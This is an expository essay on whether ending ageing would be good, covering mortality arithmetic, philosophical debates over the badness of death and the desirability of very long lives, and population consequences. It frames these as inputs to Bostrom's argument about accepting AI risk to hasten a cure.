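# Defeating ageing and death: whether it would be good, and what it implies for AI risk and the long-term future

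## What defeating death would mean, and how AI enters the question

Demographers measure ageing as the rise in a person's chance of dying with age. In rich countries, a healthy 20-year-old has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old's chance is several in a hundred. No treatment yet stops that rise. Many people now expect advanced artificial intelligence to find one, and some of them conclude that the world should build such AI soon, even at a serious risk of catastrophe, because people will die during any delay.

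The AI they have in mind is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system would be better at design than the best chemists and better at planning than the best generals, which is why it figures in both the hopes and the fears. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the case for accepting the risk in detail, though he adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Whether the case holds depends partly on AI and partly on much older questions about how bad death is and whose lives count.

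### Four different aims

"Defeating death" can mean a longer healthy life, the end of ageing, immortality, or bringing back the dead. An argument for one of these often doesn't support the others.

Drugs that slowed ageing would give people more healthy years before decline sets in. *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of slowed ageing, considers a tentative projection by Richard Miller in which the average lifespan reaches 112 and the longest lives reach 140. People would still die of the diseases of old age in similar numbers, but later. Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*, sorted 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do most harm. They calculated that eliminating every disease whose burden climbs steadily with age would raise global life expectancy by only 17.4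 years, to a little over 90. Old people would still be vulnerable to everything else, including intestinal and respiratory infections.

Ending ageing would mean that a person's yearly chance of dying no longer rises with age. A 300-year-old would be as likely to survive the next year as a 30-year-old. Either could still drown, die of pneumonia or be killed in a car crash.

Immortality, in the strict sense, means being unable to die, and no medical treatment could confer it. *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard's term "medical immortality" for a weaker condition, in which a person is immune to disease and ageing but could still be killed. Even that goes further than ending ageing, which would leave disease in place. The distinction matters ethically because a life that nobody can leave is far more frightening than one with no fixed end. *Is death bad?*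 defends only the freedom to postpone death, perhaps indefinitely, and rejects compulsory immortality, though its author remains undecided on the larger question. The essay also calls for lasting youth as well as longer life. In the myth, Apollo gave the Sibyl of Cumae a long life without lasting youth, and she shrivelled until only her voice remained.

A cure for ageing would not help anyone who died before it came. The hope for them is brain preservation, which means storing a brain or body after legal death, by cold or chemical fixation, until some later technology can revive the person. Cryonics is the best-known form. If it worked, people who died while we waited for safer AI could be revived later, so waiting would do less harm.

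### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

The mortality hazard, or the chance of dying per year, normally rises with age. In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) put the increase at about 10% for each year of age in the range where most people die. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* finds roughly the same rate of increase for cardiovascular disease and cancer in data from 2020. At that rate, the risk doubles about every seven years and grows more than a hundredfold in fifty, which is why so few people reach 110, however healthy they were at 30.

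Without ageing, the hazard of death would no longer compound with age. If it stays at a constant level m per year, the share of a group still alive after t years is e^(−mt). The average remaining life is then 1/m years, just as a six, which has a one-in-six chance on each throw of a die, takes six throws on average to come up. Half the group has died after (ln 2)/m years, or about 0.69/m.

Bostrom takes his constant death rate from healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, whose risk of dying is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. At about 0.07%, or one death a year among 1,400 people, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, and half the people would be dead after about 970. The average is higher than the median because a minority would live far longer than most. About 7% would die in the first hundred years, and 12% would still be alive after three thousand.

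These estimates depend heavily on the age at which the risk of death is frozen. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect from Swiss life tables. Freezing the risk at its level for 8-year-olds, the safest age in the Swiss data, gives a median lifespan of 10,395 years. Freezing it at 20 gives 1,992 years, at 30 it gives 1,759, and at 110 it gives one more year. The paper's main result concerns somatic mutations, which are errors that build up in the DNA of the body's cells over a lifetime. If medicine fixed every other cause of ageing but left these, the median would be only 146 to 194 years, chiefly because the body does not replace lost neurons and heart muscle cells. So the figure of 1,400 years assumes a complete cure, and a cure that missed a single process might yield a small fraction of that.

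Bostrom calls his figure conservative because superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicide. But the figure could also be too high, because the life tables behind it come from peaceful countries, and someone who lives for a thousand years has to survive every disaster in that time. If a war or pandemic killed one person in twenty once a century, the yearly risk of death would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, and the average life would fall from 1,400 years to a little over 800.

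The cure also doesn't have to arrive all at once. De Grey pointed out that if medicine lowered death rates at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk of dying would roughly stop rising with age, even before ageing was fully cured. He called this pace "actuarial escape velocity". He estimated that if medicine reached this pace and kept it up, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Much of the impatience about AI comes from the idea that a delay of a few years could separate people who just miss the cure from people who live for centuries.

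### How many people die, and how many of ageing

About 170,000 people die every day. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) derives 170,463 a day for 2024 from United Nations figures. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023) now gives 63 million deaths for 2025, or nearly 173,000 a day. The Global Burden of Disease study gives a slightly lower figure of 60.1 million deaths in 2023, according to The Tribune, or about 165,000 a day, but the difference doesn't affect the argument about AI.

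The share of deaths due to ageing is harder to estimate, but the usual figure is two-thirds. The ethicist Julian Savulescu told the World Economic Forum in 2009 that 100,000 of the 150,000 people who died each day died of age-related causes. De Grey reaches the same proportion in *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine* by counting anything that kills older people as death from ageing. He argues that Alzheimer's disease, like any other disease of old age, is a late stage of a process that goes on throughout life. Big Think's *The Future of Immortality* reports that he also describes the 100,000 as people who die of causes that rarely kill young adults. Two-thirds of the present toll would be about 113,000 deaths a day.

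That is a broad definition, and much of the resulting figure depends on it. Other researchers measure disease burden, the years of healthy life lost to illness and early death, and attribute a smaller share of it to ageing. In *Measuring population ageing*, Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019) identified 92 diseases whose incidence rises ever more steeply with age, and attributed 51.3% of the adult burden in 2017 to them. Ashwin and colleagues, who include children, get just over two-fifths. These results don't really conflict with de Grey's, because a death at 80 takes away fewer years than a death at 8, so deaths in old age make up a smaller share of the burden than of all deaths.

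At the 0.07% yearly risk of death in Bostrom's 1,400-year scenario, about 16,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive would die each day. The scenario therefore removes nine-tenths of all deaths, well beyond the two-thirds that de Grey attributes to ageing. The extra lives saved include most of the 4.67 million children who died before the age of five in 2023, and many adults who died young from infection, violence or poor medical care. A treatment for ageing alone would not achieve this, because the scenario gives everyone the safety of a rich country as well as a youthful body.

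### The dragon and the dispute of 2026

The hope of defeating ageing and death is ancient. The philosopher Larry Temkin remarked on Public Ethics Radio that people were looking for the fountain of youth long before Ponce de León, the explorer who, according to legend, searched for it in Florida. By the early 2000s, de Grey had a research plan to repair seven kinds of molecular and cellular damage, and the bioethicist Leon Kass had become a prominent opponent, urging people to resist the "siren song" of conquering ageing and death. Cato Unbound (2007) hosted a debate between de Grey, who saw a duty to "fight aging to the death", and respondents who included Diana Schaub of the US President's Council on Bioethics.

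The best-known piece from those years is a fairy tale, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom 2002), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening and, as it grows, a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver them. His adviser on morality says that finitude is a blessing, in phrases that Bostrom took mostly verbatim from real authors, with a footnote to Kass. At a public hearing, a small boy says that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The kingdom then spends twelve years building a missile and uses it to kill the dragon.

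Bostrom compares ageing to the dragon in his fable and argues that humanity has compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He argues for more healthy years, and says that extra years of sickness would be pointless. His figure of roughly 70 deaths a minute comes to about 100,000 a day, which matches de Grey's estimate of deaths from ageing alone.

The fable supports caution as well as the haste that readers mostly remember it for. The king does end by asking why they started so late. But when his chief scientist reports, a week before the planned launch, that the missile is ready, he thinks for almost an hour and sends her back to check everything again. Firing at once would save seven hundred thousand people, while a miss would set the project back about four years. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, that delay would mean about 146 million deaths, so the extra week is worth it if it lowers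 the chance of a miss by even half a percentage point.

The parallel with AI fails at that point, because if the missile in the fable misses, the kingdom can build another. People who fear superintelligence fear a failure that nobody survives. That is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

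That fear led Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied in 2026 that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Other writers had compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

### The argument as a chain

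Bostrom's reply takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective. In this report, that means that only the interests of people who already exist count in the choice. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. If the choice is between one person living 800 years and ten people living 80 years each, one after another, and only the first person is alive today, the person-affecting view favours the single long life. The impersonal view counts all ten lives and may well favour them. The two views differ even more over extinction. Both count the deaths of some eight billion people, but the impersonal view also counts every later generation that would have lived.

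With those terms in hand, the argument for building superintelligence despite the danger has four links.

1. Death is bad for the person who dies, and a much longer life would be good. The next section tests this, and the one after it asks whether what is good for each person would also be good for society and for later generations.
2. Advanced AI could end ageing. The section on forecasts examines how likely that is and how soon it might happen.
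3. Delay therefore costs lives. This holds only if the cure would come sooner with faster AI, and in time for people now living. The section on waiting sets those deaths against the safety that time can buy, and a later one looks at spending on safety and at ways to make delay less costly.
4. So some risk of catastrophe is worth taking. Almost anyone would accept one chance in a billion, so the dispute is about how much. One section works out what a longer life could justify for people now alive. Others ask who may impose the risk on whom, and what happens to the answer when people not yet born count.

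The section on the people who build AI is somewhat separate from the main argument. Some of them hope to escape death themselves, which affects how far to trust their judgement of the risk.

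## Whether death is bad for the person who dies, and a very long life good

Most people think death is among the worst things that can happen to a person, and that a longer life would be better if it were healthy. Philosophers have attacked both beliefs. Epicurus argued that death does not harm the dead, and Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. These are separate disputes, since someone could think dying at 20 is a terrible loss and still doubt anybody should want to live to 1,000.

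### Epicurus's argument

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written about 2,300 years ago, Epicurus told a follower to get used to the idea that death "is nothing to us". He reasoned that good and bad require awareness, which death ends. He added that death has not come while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it has. He therefore thought it foolish to suffer now over something that will not hurt when it comes.

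The argument concerns being dead. It doesn't cover the pain of dying or the grief of the people left behind.

Epicurus had another, less famous reason for not wanting a longer life. He defined pleasure as freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble, and he thought that a person who had reached that state lacked nothing. So he said the wise seek the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as they choose the tastier food over the bigger portion. This assumes that a life can reach a point where more time would not make it better, and that anyone with plain food and a calm mind can get there. But someone who prefers tastier food may still want more of it, and few people would say that a contented life of 25 years contains everything that a contented life of 80 does.

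If Epicurus is right, a painless death at 20 is no worse for the person than one at 100, and a murderer who kills a sleeping man does him no harm. This is very hard to believe, but its implausibility doesn't show where the reasoning goes wrong. Rosenbaum, a modern defender of Epicurus, sets aside how people feel about death or could learn to feel about it. He is right to treat that as a separate question, because the dead might still have lost something even if everyone could be talked out of fearing death.

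### What the dead lose

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) replied with the deprivation account, which most philosophers now accept in some form. On this account, death is bad for a person because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had.

Nagel agrees with Epicurus that being dead is not unpleasant. He points out that nobody thinks Shakespeare has suffered more from death than Proust, although Shakespeare has been dead three centuries longer. He adds that if doctors could freeze people for three hundred years and then revive them to finish their lives, the gap would be inconvenient, since their friends would have died and the language would have changed, but it would be nothing like dying.

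Epicurus assumed that nothing can harm us unless we experience it. Nagel's counterexample is a man whose friends betray him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. Most of us think he is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Finding out would upset him because betrayal is bad, and it would be odd to say that betrayal is bad only because finding out is upsetting. A closer parallel to death is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented baby. People still pity him, because they are thinking of the man he was and could have been.

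That leaves the puzzle of when the dead person suffers the loss. Nagel thinks that a misfortune needn't happen at a particular time. He gives the example of Abraham Lincoln, who was taller than Louis XIV, though not at any particular time. This answer may not satisfy everyone, but being unable to say when a loss occurs is a weak reason for thinking that nobody has lost anything.

Lucretius, a Roman poet and follower of Epicurus, gave a different argument. Nobody is troubled by the endless time before their own birth, and the time after death is its mirror image, so it shouldn't trouble us either. Nagel replies that death deprives people of time they could have had, which the timing of their birth does not. A woman who dies at 40 could have lived to 80, but she couldn't have been born a century earlier, because any child born then would have been somebody else.

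In a footnote, Nagel admits that this reply troubles him. Robert Nozick had suggested imagining that people grow from spores that have existed for ages and could have hatched thousands of years earlier. Someone who hatched late would have missed thousands of years of life and might well regret it, but would hardly feel about those years as people feel about death. Nagel concludes that his account leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness, and he suspects this is because we have different attitudes to the past and the future. For instance, people care much more about future pain than about past pain.

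The footnote is more relevant to why we dread death than to whether we lose by dying. The late-hatching person did miss those years. So Lucretius may have shown that the deprivation account cannot fully explain our feelings about death, but early death can still be a great loss.

### How long a life it is reasonable to hope for

Nagel thought the most serious objection was that perhaps a person can be deprived only of what members of the species can normally expect. On this view, blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for us if humans were naturally blind. People usually call Keats's death at 25 tragic, but not Tolstoy's at 82.

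Nagel answers that humans, unlike moles, know what they are missing. A person's life, as they experience it, has no natural stopping point. Something can also be harmful even if everyone suffers it. If every human death came after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad. Nagel says that if people normally lived for a thousand years, a death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may simply be a more widespread one.

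On the deprivation account, how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an 85-year-old woman dies of pneumonia today. Had she recovered, she might have lived another six years, so the pneumonia deprived her of those years. Had there been a cure for ageing, she might have lived for centuries more. People who died of old age in 1700 also missed those centuries, but nobody then could have provided them. If someone dies a year before a cure arrives, and the cure could have come two years sooner, people could have given them the chance to live that long. The deprivation account therefore gives much more weight to long lives that people could bring about than to those that are merely imaginable.

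### A death at 20 and a death at 85

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has compared two ways of measuring what a person loses by dying. In the simpler one, which he calls the Life Comparative Account, the loss is the value of the life the person would have had without this death, minus the value of the life they did have.

This gives sensible answers for adults, but McMahan points out in *Early Death and Later Suffering* that it also implies that the worst time to die is immediately after beginning to exist. A 28-week fetus would lose more by dying than a teenager would. He notes that the Global Burden of Disease study has used this measure, counting lives from birth. On its figures, saving a group of very premature babies could take priority over saving a larger group of ten-year-olds, which he calls a terrible mistake.

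His alternative begins with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers, whose own higher brains have been destroyed. Two people wake up. They can't both be the original man, since they are two people, yet he seems to have kept nearly everything that matters in survival. Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about our own future because of psychological connections, such as memories, lasting beliefs and desires, and a continuing character. These connections can be strong or weak, unlike being the same person, which is all or nothing.

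On McMahan's view in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, a person's stake in a future good depends on how large the good is and how strongly the person is now connected to the person who will enjoy it. The connections must run through the same working brain, so a perfect replica would not count. A fetus would have almost no connection to the adult it might become, so it loses little by dying, even though the life ahead of it is long.

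To see what difference this makes, take a 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived another 62 years and an 85-year-old who would have lived another 6, which is roughly normal in a rich country today. Assume that every year of life is equally good. Now suppose that ageing has ended and that both are in good health and face the yearly risk of death of about 0.07% described earlier. Each would then live another 1,400 years on average.

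McMahan doesn't say how fast the connections weaken. If, for illustration, their strength halves every 30 years, a year of life 30 years ahead counts for half and one 60 years ahead for a quarter. Losing the next T years is then equivalent to losing (30/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/30)) years at full weight. If ageing were ended, the total loss would be about 42 full-weight years, with each future year also weighted by the chance of surviving to it.

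| Loss to the person who dies, in years | At 20, today | At 85, today | At 20, ageing ended | At 85, ageing ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Life Comparative Account | 62 | 6 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| McMahan, with connections halving every 30 years | 33 | 5.6 | 42 | 42 |

Today, both ways of measuring the loss make the death at 20 much worse. Once ageing has ended, they make the deaths equally bad, because the 85-year-old has as much life ahead as the 20-year-old. (Someone might still feel that the 20-year-old has been treated worse, having had so little life, but that is a point about fairness between people, which comes up later.) McMahan's measure could even make the death at 85 worse, since one might guess that people often change more between 20 and 50 than between 85 and 115. If the younger person's connections halved every 20 years and the older person's every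 40, the loss would be about 28 years for the younger person and 55 for the older.

If every year counts equally, ending ageing makes the 20-year-old's future more than twenty times as valuable. On McMahan's measure, at the assumed rate, it raises that value by only about a quarter. Even if psychological connections to one's future self took a century to halve, the 20-year-old's stake would rise only from 50 weighted years to about 131. The 85-year-old gains a great deal on any of these assumptions. So on McMahan's view, ending ageing matters enormously to the old and rather less to the young, and the later centuries matter little to anyone alive now.

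In *The Badness of Dying Early*, the philosopher and economist John Broome describes two ways of reading McMahan's account and raises a problem for each. One problem involves a life in three stages, with values of 1, −1 and 4. This life has a total value of 4, so it is better than a life that stops after the first stage, which has a total of 1. But at the end of the first stage, a person with only a weak connection to the third might do best to die, to avoid the bad second stage. The shorter life would then be both worse and better than the longer one.

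McMahan replies that this confuses the question of how good a whole life is with the question of what a person has reason to care about at a particular moment. The answers can differ without contradiction.

That seems logically right to me, but it limits what we can learn from his measure about very long lives. The 42 years are what a person has at stake today. At 500, the same person would again have about 42 years at stake, and would have enjoyed nearly five centuries of life in between. A life of 1,400 years could be far better than one of 80, even if a 20-year-old has only modest reason to prefer it.

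### The Makropulos dilemma

The deprivation account assumes that the lost years would have been good ones. In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, Bernard Williams argued that the years would stop being good if a life went on long enough. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos's father tested an elixir of life on her, and it has kept her physically in early middle age for three hundred years. Now joyless and indifferent to everything, she refuses another dose and dies.

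Williams disagreed with Epicurus. He thought death is usually an evil because it frustrates what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish her novel or see her children grow up needs to stay alive for that. Other desires are conditional on being alive anyway. A man may want a painkiller while he is alive, even if he would be glad to die. Elina still had conditional desires but no longer had categorical ones.

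*The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) sets out the argument in steps. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy each categorical desire or lose interest in it. If nothing replaces those desires, the person keeps the same character and becomes intolerably bored. If new and quite different desires replace them, the person escapes boredom but turns into someone the original person would barely recognise. Either way, the person has no reason now to want to live that long.

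Williams meant this as an argument against immortality, but Elina isn't immortal. She has to keep taking the elixir, and she can stop. Her situation is very close to the end of ageing with the option to die. She is also only 337 (Williams says 342), and at a yearly risk of death of 0.07%, four out of five young adults would live that long. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler also noticed that the complaint about exhausted desires has nothing to do with immortality as such. So we can't dismiss the argument just because nobody is proposing to make people unable to die.

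### Whether boredom is inevitable

John Martin Fischer has been replying to Williams since 1994. He distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times, such as climbing Everest, from those they want again and again. Good food, music, sex and prayer are repeatable if people space them out. People soon tire of a favourite song played on a loop, but they can enjoy it for a lifetime if they hear it once a month. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin 2014) quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who said he still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

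Shelly Kagan doubts this would last. He says a person who had seen millions of great paintings would still find new ones, but they wouldn't be new in a way that mattered. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect he is picturing life as a library with a fixed number of books. People keep writing novels, and an old novel reads differently after another fifty years of experience. They also think Kagan treats art as a source of information that a person could exhaust. It would be bizarre to say of friendship, "I've had many friends and I've got what there is to get out of them."

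The pleasures alone aren't a full answer to Williams. A life of good dinners and music might be pleasant without containing anything worth living for, and Fischer accepts that much of what we value would be missing from it. Projects directed at other people and the world are a better answer, because nobody expects physics, medicine or raising children to be finished in three centuries, and a person who tires of one can take up another.

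Forgetting would also make a very long life less boring. Christopher Belshaw points out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring only if you remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds the idea of an endless life kept interesting by forgetting "nauseating", since the person would unknowingly reach the same goals infinitely many times. But that objection applies only to an endless life. In a long but finite one, rereading *Middlemarch* after two hundred years, with only a vague memory of the plot, sounds like an attraction.

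The boredom argument may still hold, but only for some people. Connie Rosati, quoted by Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, says that we all know people who find almost everything interesting, and others who are content with very little. People with narrow interests and a low tolerance for repetition might end up like Elina. Nobody knows how common that would be, because nobody has lived past 122, and the boredom of today's very old people is hard to separate from pain, deafness and the loss of friends.

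Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* considers a harder case, a world in which technology has solved every practical problem and human effort is no longer needed. He separates the feeling of boredom, which technology could switch off, from the question of whether life would still be objectively interesting. On the second question, he points to sources of value that don't depend on being useful, including pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, purposes that people set themselves, and ties to other people and to traditions. Ending ageing would not by itself create such a world, and people of 300 would still have plenty of real problems to work on. Switching off boredom may also fail to escape Williams's dilemma, because a person whose brain has been altered so that nothing ever bores them could have changed so much that a longer life no longer serves the aims that made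 them want it.

### Becoming someone else

McMahan imagines that you are 20 and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you sixty happy years but transform your personality. You would hate the sports you enjoy now, love music you can't stand, befriend people who now irritate you, and spend your time on projects that seem bizarre to you today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. If they are right, people want more than survival when they want to go on living.

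But the treatment changes people overnight, whereas centuries of ordinary life would change them gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope. No thread runs the whole length, but they overlap, so the things the person cares about never all stop at once. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. A young radical might be no happier to learn that he will become a reactionary over forty years than to learn that he will become one overnight.

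David Benatar's objection seems to me the strongest.

A small child has almost none of the desires she will have at 40, and might be baffled or dismayed by the adult she will become. One of Pereira and Timmerman wanted to be a professional footballer but became a philosopher. If a complete change of desires removed the reason to go on living, young children would have no reason to grow up. Williams's defenders could say that such a change removes the reason only in very long lives, but they would need to explain why.

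McMahan's account handles the case of the child better than Williams's. It implies that a small child has a weaker stake in her life at 40 than a teenager has, which is at least arguable, but not that she has none. The same goes for a 30-year-old's stake in her life at 800. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, describes how people outgrow their commitments even within a normal lifespan, until their earlier plans no longer bind them. He expects this to become standard in much longer lives.

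So gradual change gives a person reason to care less today about the distant centuries, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to die at 100. At every age, whether 100 or 799, a person is closely connected to the person they will be a year later.

One remaining worry is that a very long life could erode a person's ideals. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and expects to grow less idealistic. He signs away the land in advance and makes his wife promise never to let his older self undo it. Someone with firm ideals might reasonably fear a similar change over six hundred years. That fear depends on which way the person expects to change, though, and people can also change for the better.

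### Whether life needs a deadline

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2013) makes a deeper claim than Williams. He thinks we need to die to live lives in which things matter to us. Separately, he thinks we also need other people to go on living after us. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he calls the fear of death reasonable but still maintains that personal immortality would undermine our confidence in what we value. He wrote that an eternal life "would, in a sense, be no life at all".

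Another essay from IEET reconstructs his reasons. We understand a life as a series of stages, and what counts as success depends on the stage, so learning to read is an achievement at five but not at forty. Ideas such as danger, illness, health and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. Choices matter because time is short, so taking one path means giving up another. An immortal could always take the other path later.

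The essay points out that Scheffler is arguing against a life that cannot end. A person who has stopped ageing can still drown or be shot, so danger and safety keep their meaning. The point about stages is even weaker. Ferrero sees no difficulty in imagining, and wanting, a life that stays at the mature stage. He also rejects the idea that a life is a story and needs an ending to make sense. Many good lives have no single plot, and a story can resolve without ending, as a piece of music can continue after each harmonic resolution.

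Ferrero gives a fuller answer to the point about choice. He argues that choices matter because opportunities are scarce, and that opportunities would be scarce even in an endless life. A child is five for only one year, however long her parents live. Only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. A man who moves to Australia for a decade misses that decade with his friends at home, and they and their lives will have changed by the time he gets back.

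Still, some things would become less urgent. A person with a yearly risk of death of 0.07% who puts off learning the piano for ten years has only a 0.7% chance of dying in the meantime. Aaron Smuts argues that immortals would have no reason to do anything today, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that people who can still die by accident can never be sure of another chance. That is true, but a risk this small gives them little reason to hurry. A better reply is that most people act for reasons unrelated to how soon they will die. They eat because they are hungry, work because someone is waiting for the result, and call their friends because they miss them. Pereira and Timmerman add that people tend to want good things soon, and there is no obvious reason why they would stop.

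Smuts also thinks achievements would become worthless, since with infinite time anyone could write Shakespeare's plays by sheer persistence. This argument doesn't apply to ending ageing, which would not give people infinite time. At a death rate of 0.07% a year, fewer than one person in a thousand would reach the age of 10,000, and even 10,000 years is too short to produce a sonnet by typing at random.

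In his 2001 essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, Leon Kass defends mortality on moral grounds. He argues that it makes people engaged and serious, because those who know their time is limited have a reason to use it well. In his view, it also underlies our love and our sense of beauty, and makes virtue possible. He thinks a person must have a life to risk in order to be noble or brave, whereas Homer's gods, who have nothing to lose, tend to be frivolous.

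The argument about courage works against immortality but not against the end of ageing, because people who don't age can still die. A firefighter who could expect another thousand years would risk far more by entering a burning building than one who can expect another forty. Fewer firefighters might be willing to go in, which would be a loss, but those who did would be braver.

Kass's argument about seriousness is stronger, because a deadline does help people focus. But it doesn't show when the deadline should be. People with a life expectancy of 35 could have used the same argument to reject a life expectancy of 80, and they would have been wrong. Kass also thinks the wish for immortality is really a longing for wholeness, wisdom or God, which more years would not satisfy. He may be right, but many people who want to live longer have more ordinary reasons, such as wanting to see how their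 grandchildren turn out.

Ingemar Patrick Linden's 2022 book *The Case Against Death* is the fullest reply to this tradition. He calls the acceptance of death "the Wise View" and finds it in the Buddha, Socrates, Lucretius and Montaigne, among others. He rejects all its standard defences, including that death is natural, that it is harmless, that life is overrated and that a longer one would be boring. The long agreement among such thinkers is weak evidence for their view, because for as long as nobody could do anything about ageing, a philosophy that reconciled people to it was useful whether or not it was true. This doesn't refute Kass or Scheffler, whose arguments have to be answered one at a time.

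### The option to die

Even someone who finds all these replies convincing could be wrong about whether immortality would be good for them. Gorman concedes that people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but argues that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. The only way to find out would be to live far longer than anyone has. David Beglin adds that over an endless life a person might take up so many projects that each would matter less. Pereira and Timmerman reply that turning down immortality is also a gamble, because it might mean giving up an infinite amount of good.

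A simpler reply applies to ending ageing, because a person who can still choose to die doesn't have to commit to living forever. They can try two hundred years and then decide whether to continue. They risk some dull or unhappy years at the end, but they could gain centuries of good life. Gorman's argument, though powerful against a life that nobody can end, is much weaker here.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a choice that it credits to Nagel. Every Monday, in good health, you decide whether to live for another week or die painlessly in a few minutes. The essay's author would choose the week every time, even if all his projects had run out. He compares such a life to a long flight with only the crosswords in the airline magazine, where the passengers are bored but would not prefer the plane to explode.

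The example supports the modest conclusion that a life can lack any great purpose and still be better than nothing. It is less convincing as a guarantee that people who have the option to die would be able to take it when they ought to. Elina has long since stopped enjoying her life, but she spends most of Čapek's play trying to recover the formula for the elixir because she is afraid to die. Other people might go on living out of habit, or because their religion forbids suicide, or because they can't bear to tell their children.

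Having to choose when to die would also be a burden. At present, a woman of 90 who feels that she has had enough can wait to die, and nobody will ask her to justify either living or dying. If ageing ended, she might have to wait a thousand years for an accident. To die sooner, she would have to decide to, choose a day, and explain her decision to the people who love her.

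## What the end of ageing would do to society and to later generations

Ending ageing could be good for each person but bad for society as a whole. For example, a professor who is still healthy at 150 benefits from keeping her job, but if every professor does the same, hardly any young people can become professors. People who think ending ageing would be bad have mostly worried about crowding, stagnation, tyranny and inequality.

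### How large the population would grow

The most familiar worry is crowding, but crowding depends more on how many children people have than on how long they live. Suppose nobody dies and women have about 1.5 children each, so that each generation is three-quarters the size of the last. A hundred people would have 75 children, 56 grandchildren and 42 great-grandchildren. Each new generation adds fewer people, and the total never passes 400.

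To see why, let r be the size of each generation relative to the one before. All the generations together, as a multiple of the first, come to

S = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Multiplying every term by r gives the same series without the 1, so rS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − r). When r is three-quarters, S is 4. *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) uses this formula to point out that if every couple had one child, even an immortal population would only double.

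Many countries already have birth rates this low. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* lists 1.46 children per woman in Canada, 1.54 in Chile and 1.16 in China. At China's rate, the limit would be about 2.4 times the first generation. The multiple would be smaller for a whole population, because many people now alive have already had their children.

Gavrilov and Gavrilova also ran projections for Sweden, which has unusually good records. In their main scenario, the risk of death stops rising at age 60. The median lifespan rises to 134 for men and 180 for women, but the population grows by only 22% in a century, from 9.1 to 11.0 million. More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* summarises the other scenarios. The population would fall by about a third with no treatment, and by 28% if only a tenth of Swedes took the treatment. It would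 grow by 47% if the treatment made people biologically younger from the age of 40.

These projections are reassuring for a century, but less so after that. Freezing the risk of death at its level for 60-year-olds leaves it between 0.5% and 1% a year, around ten times the 0.07% in Bostrom's scenario. The projections also depend above all on how many children people are assumed to have. A woman who stays biologically 30 might be able to have children for centuries. If couples had one child every hundred years for 1,400 years, each couple would have 14, and the population would grow enormously. The Gavrilovs acknowledge the importance of fertility in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, where they decline to give a single forecast for the world and say that the result depends on assumptions about future births.

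Even two children per couple would be too many to keep the population the same size. When the number of births per year is steady, the population equals that number multiplied by the average lifespan. If the average lifespan rose from 80 years to 1,400 and births stayed steady, the population would level off at more than 17 times its former size.

One common reply is that longer lives bring birth rates down by themselves. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points out that Korea, Italy and Japan have shrinking populations and some of the longest lives in the world, and that births fell even faster than deaths when malaria killed fewer children. But while parents have an obvious reason to have fewer children if they expect them to survive, it's much less obvious why their own parents living to 300 would have the same effect.

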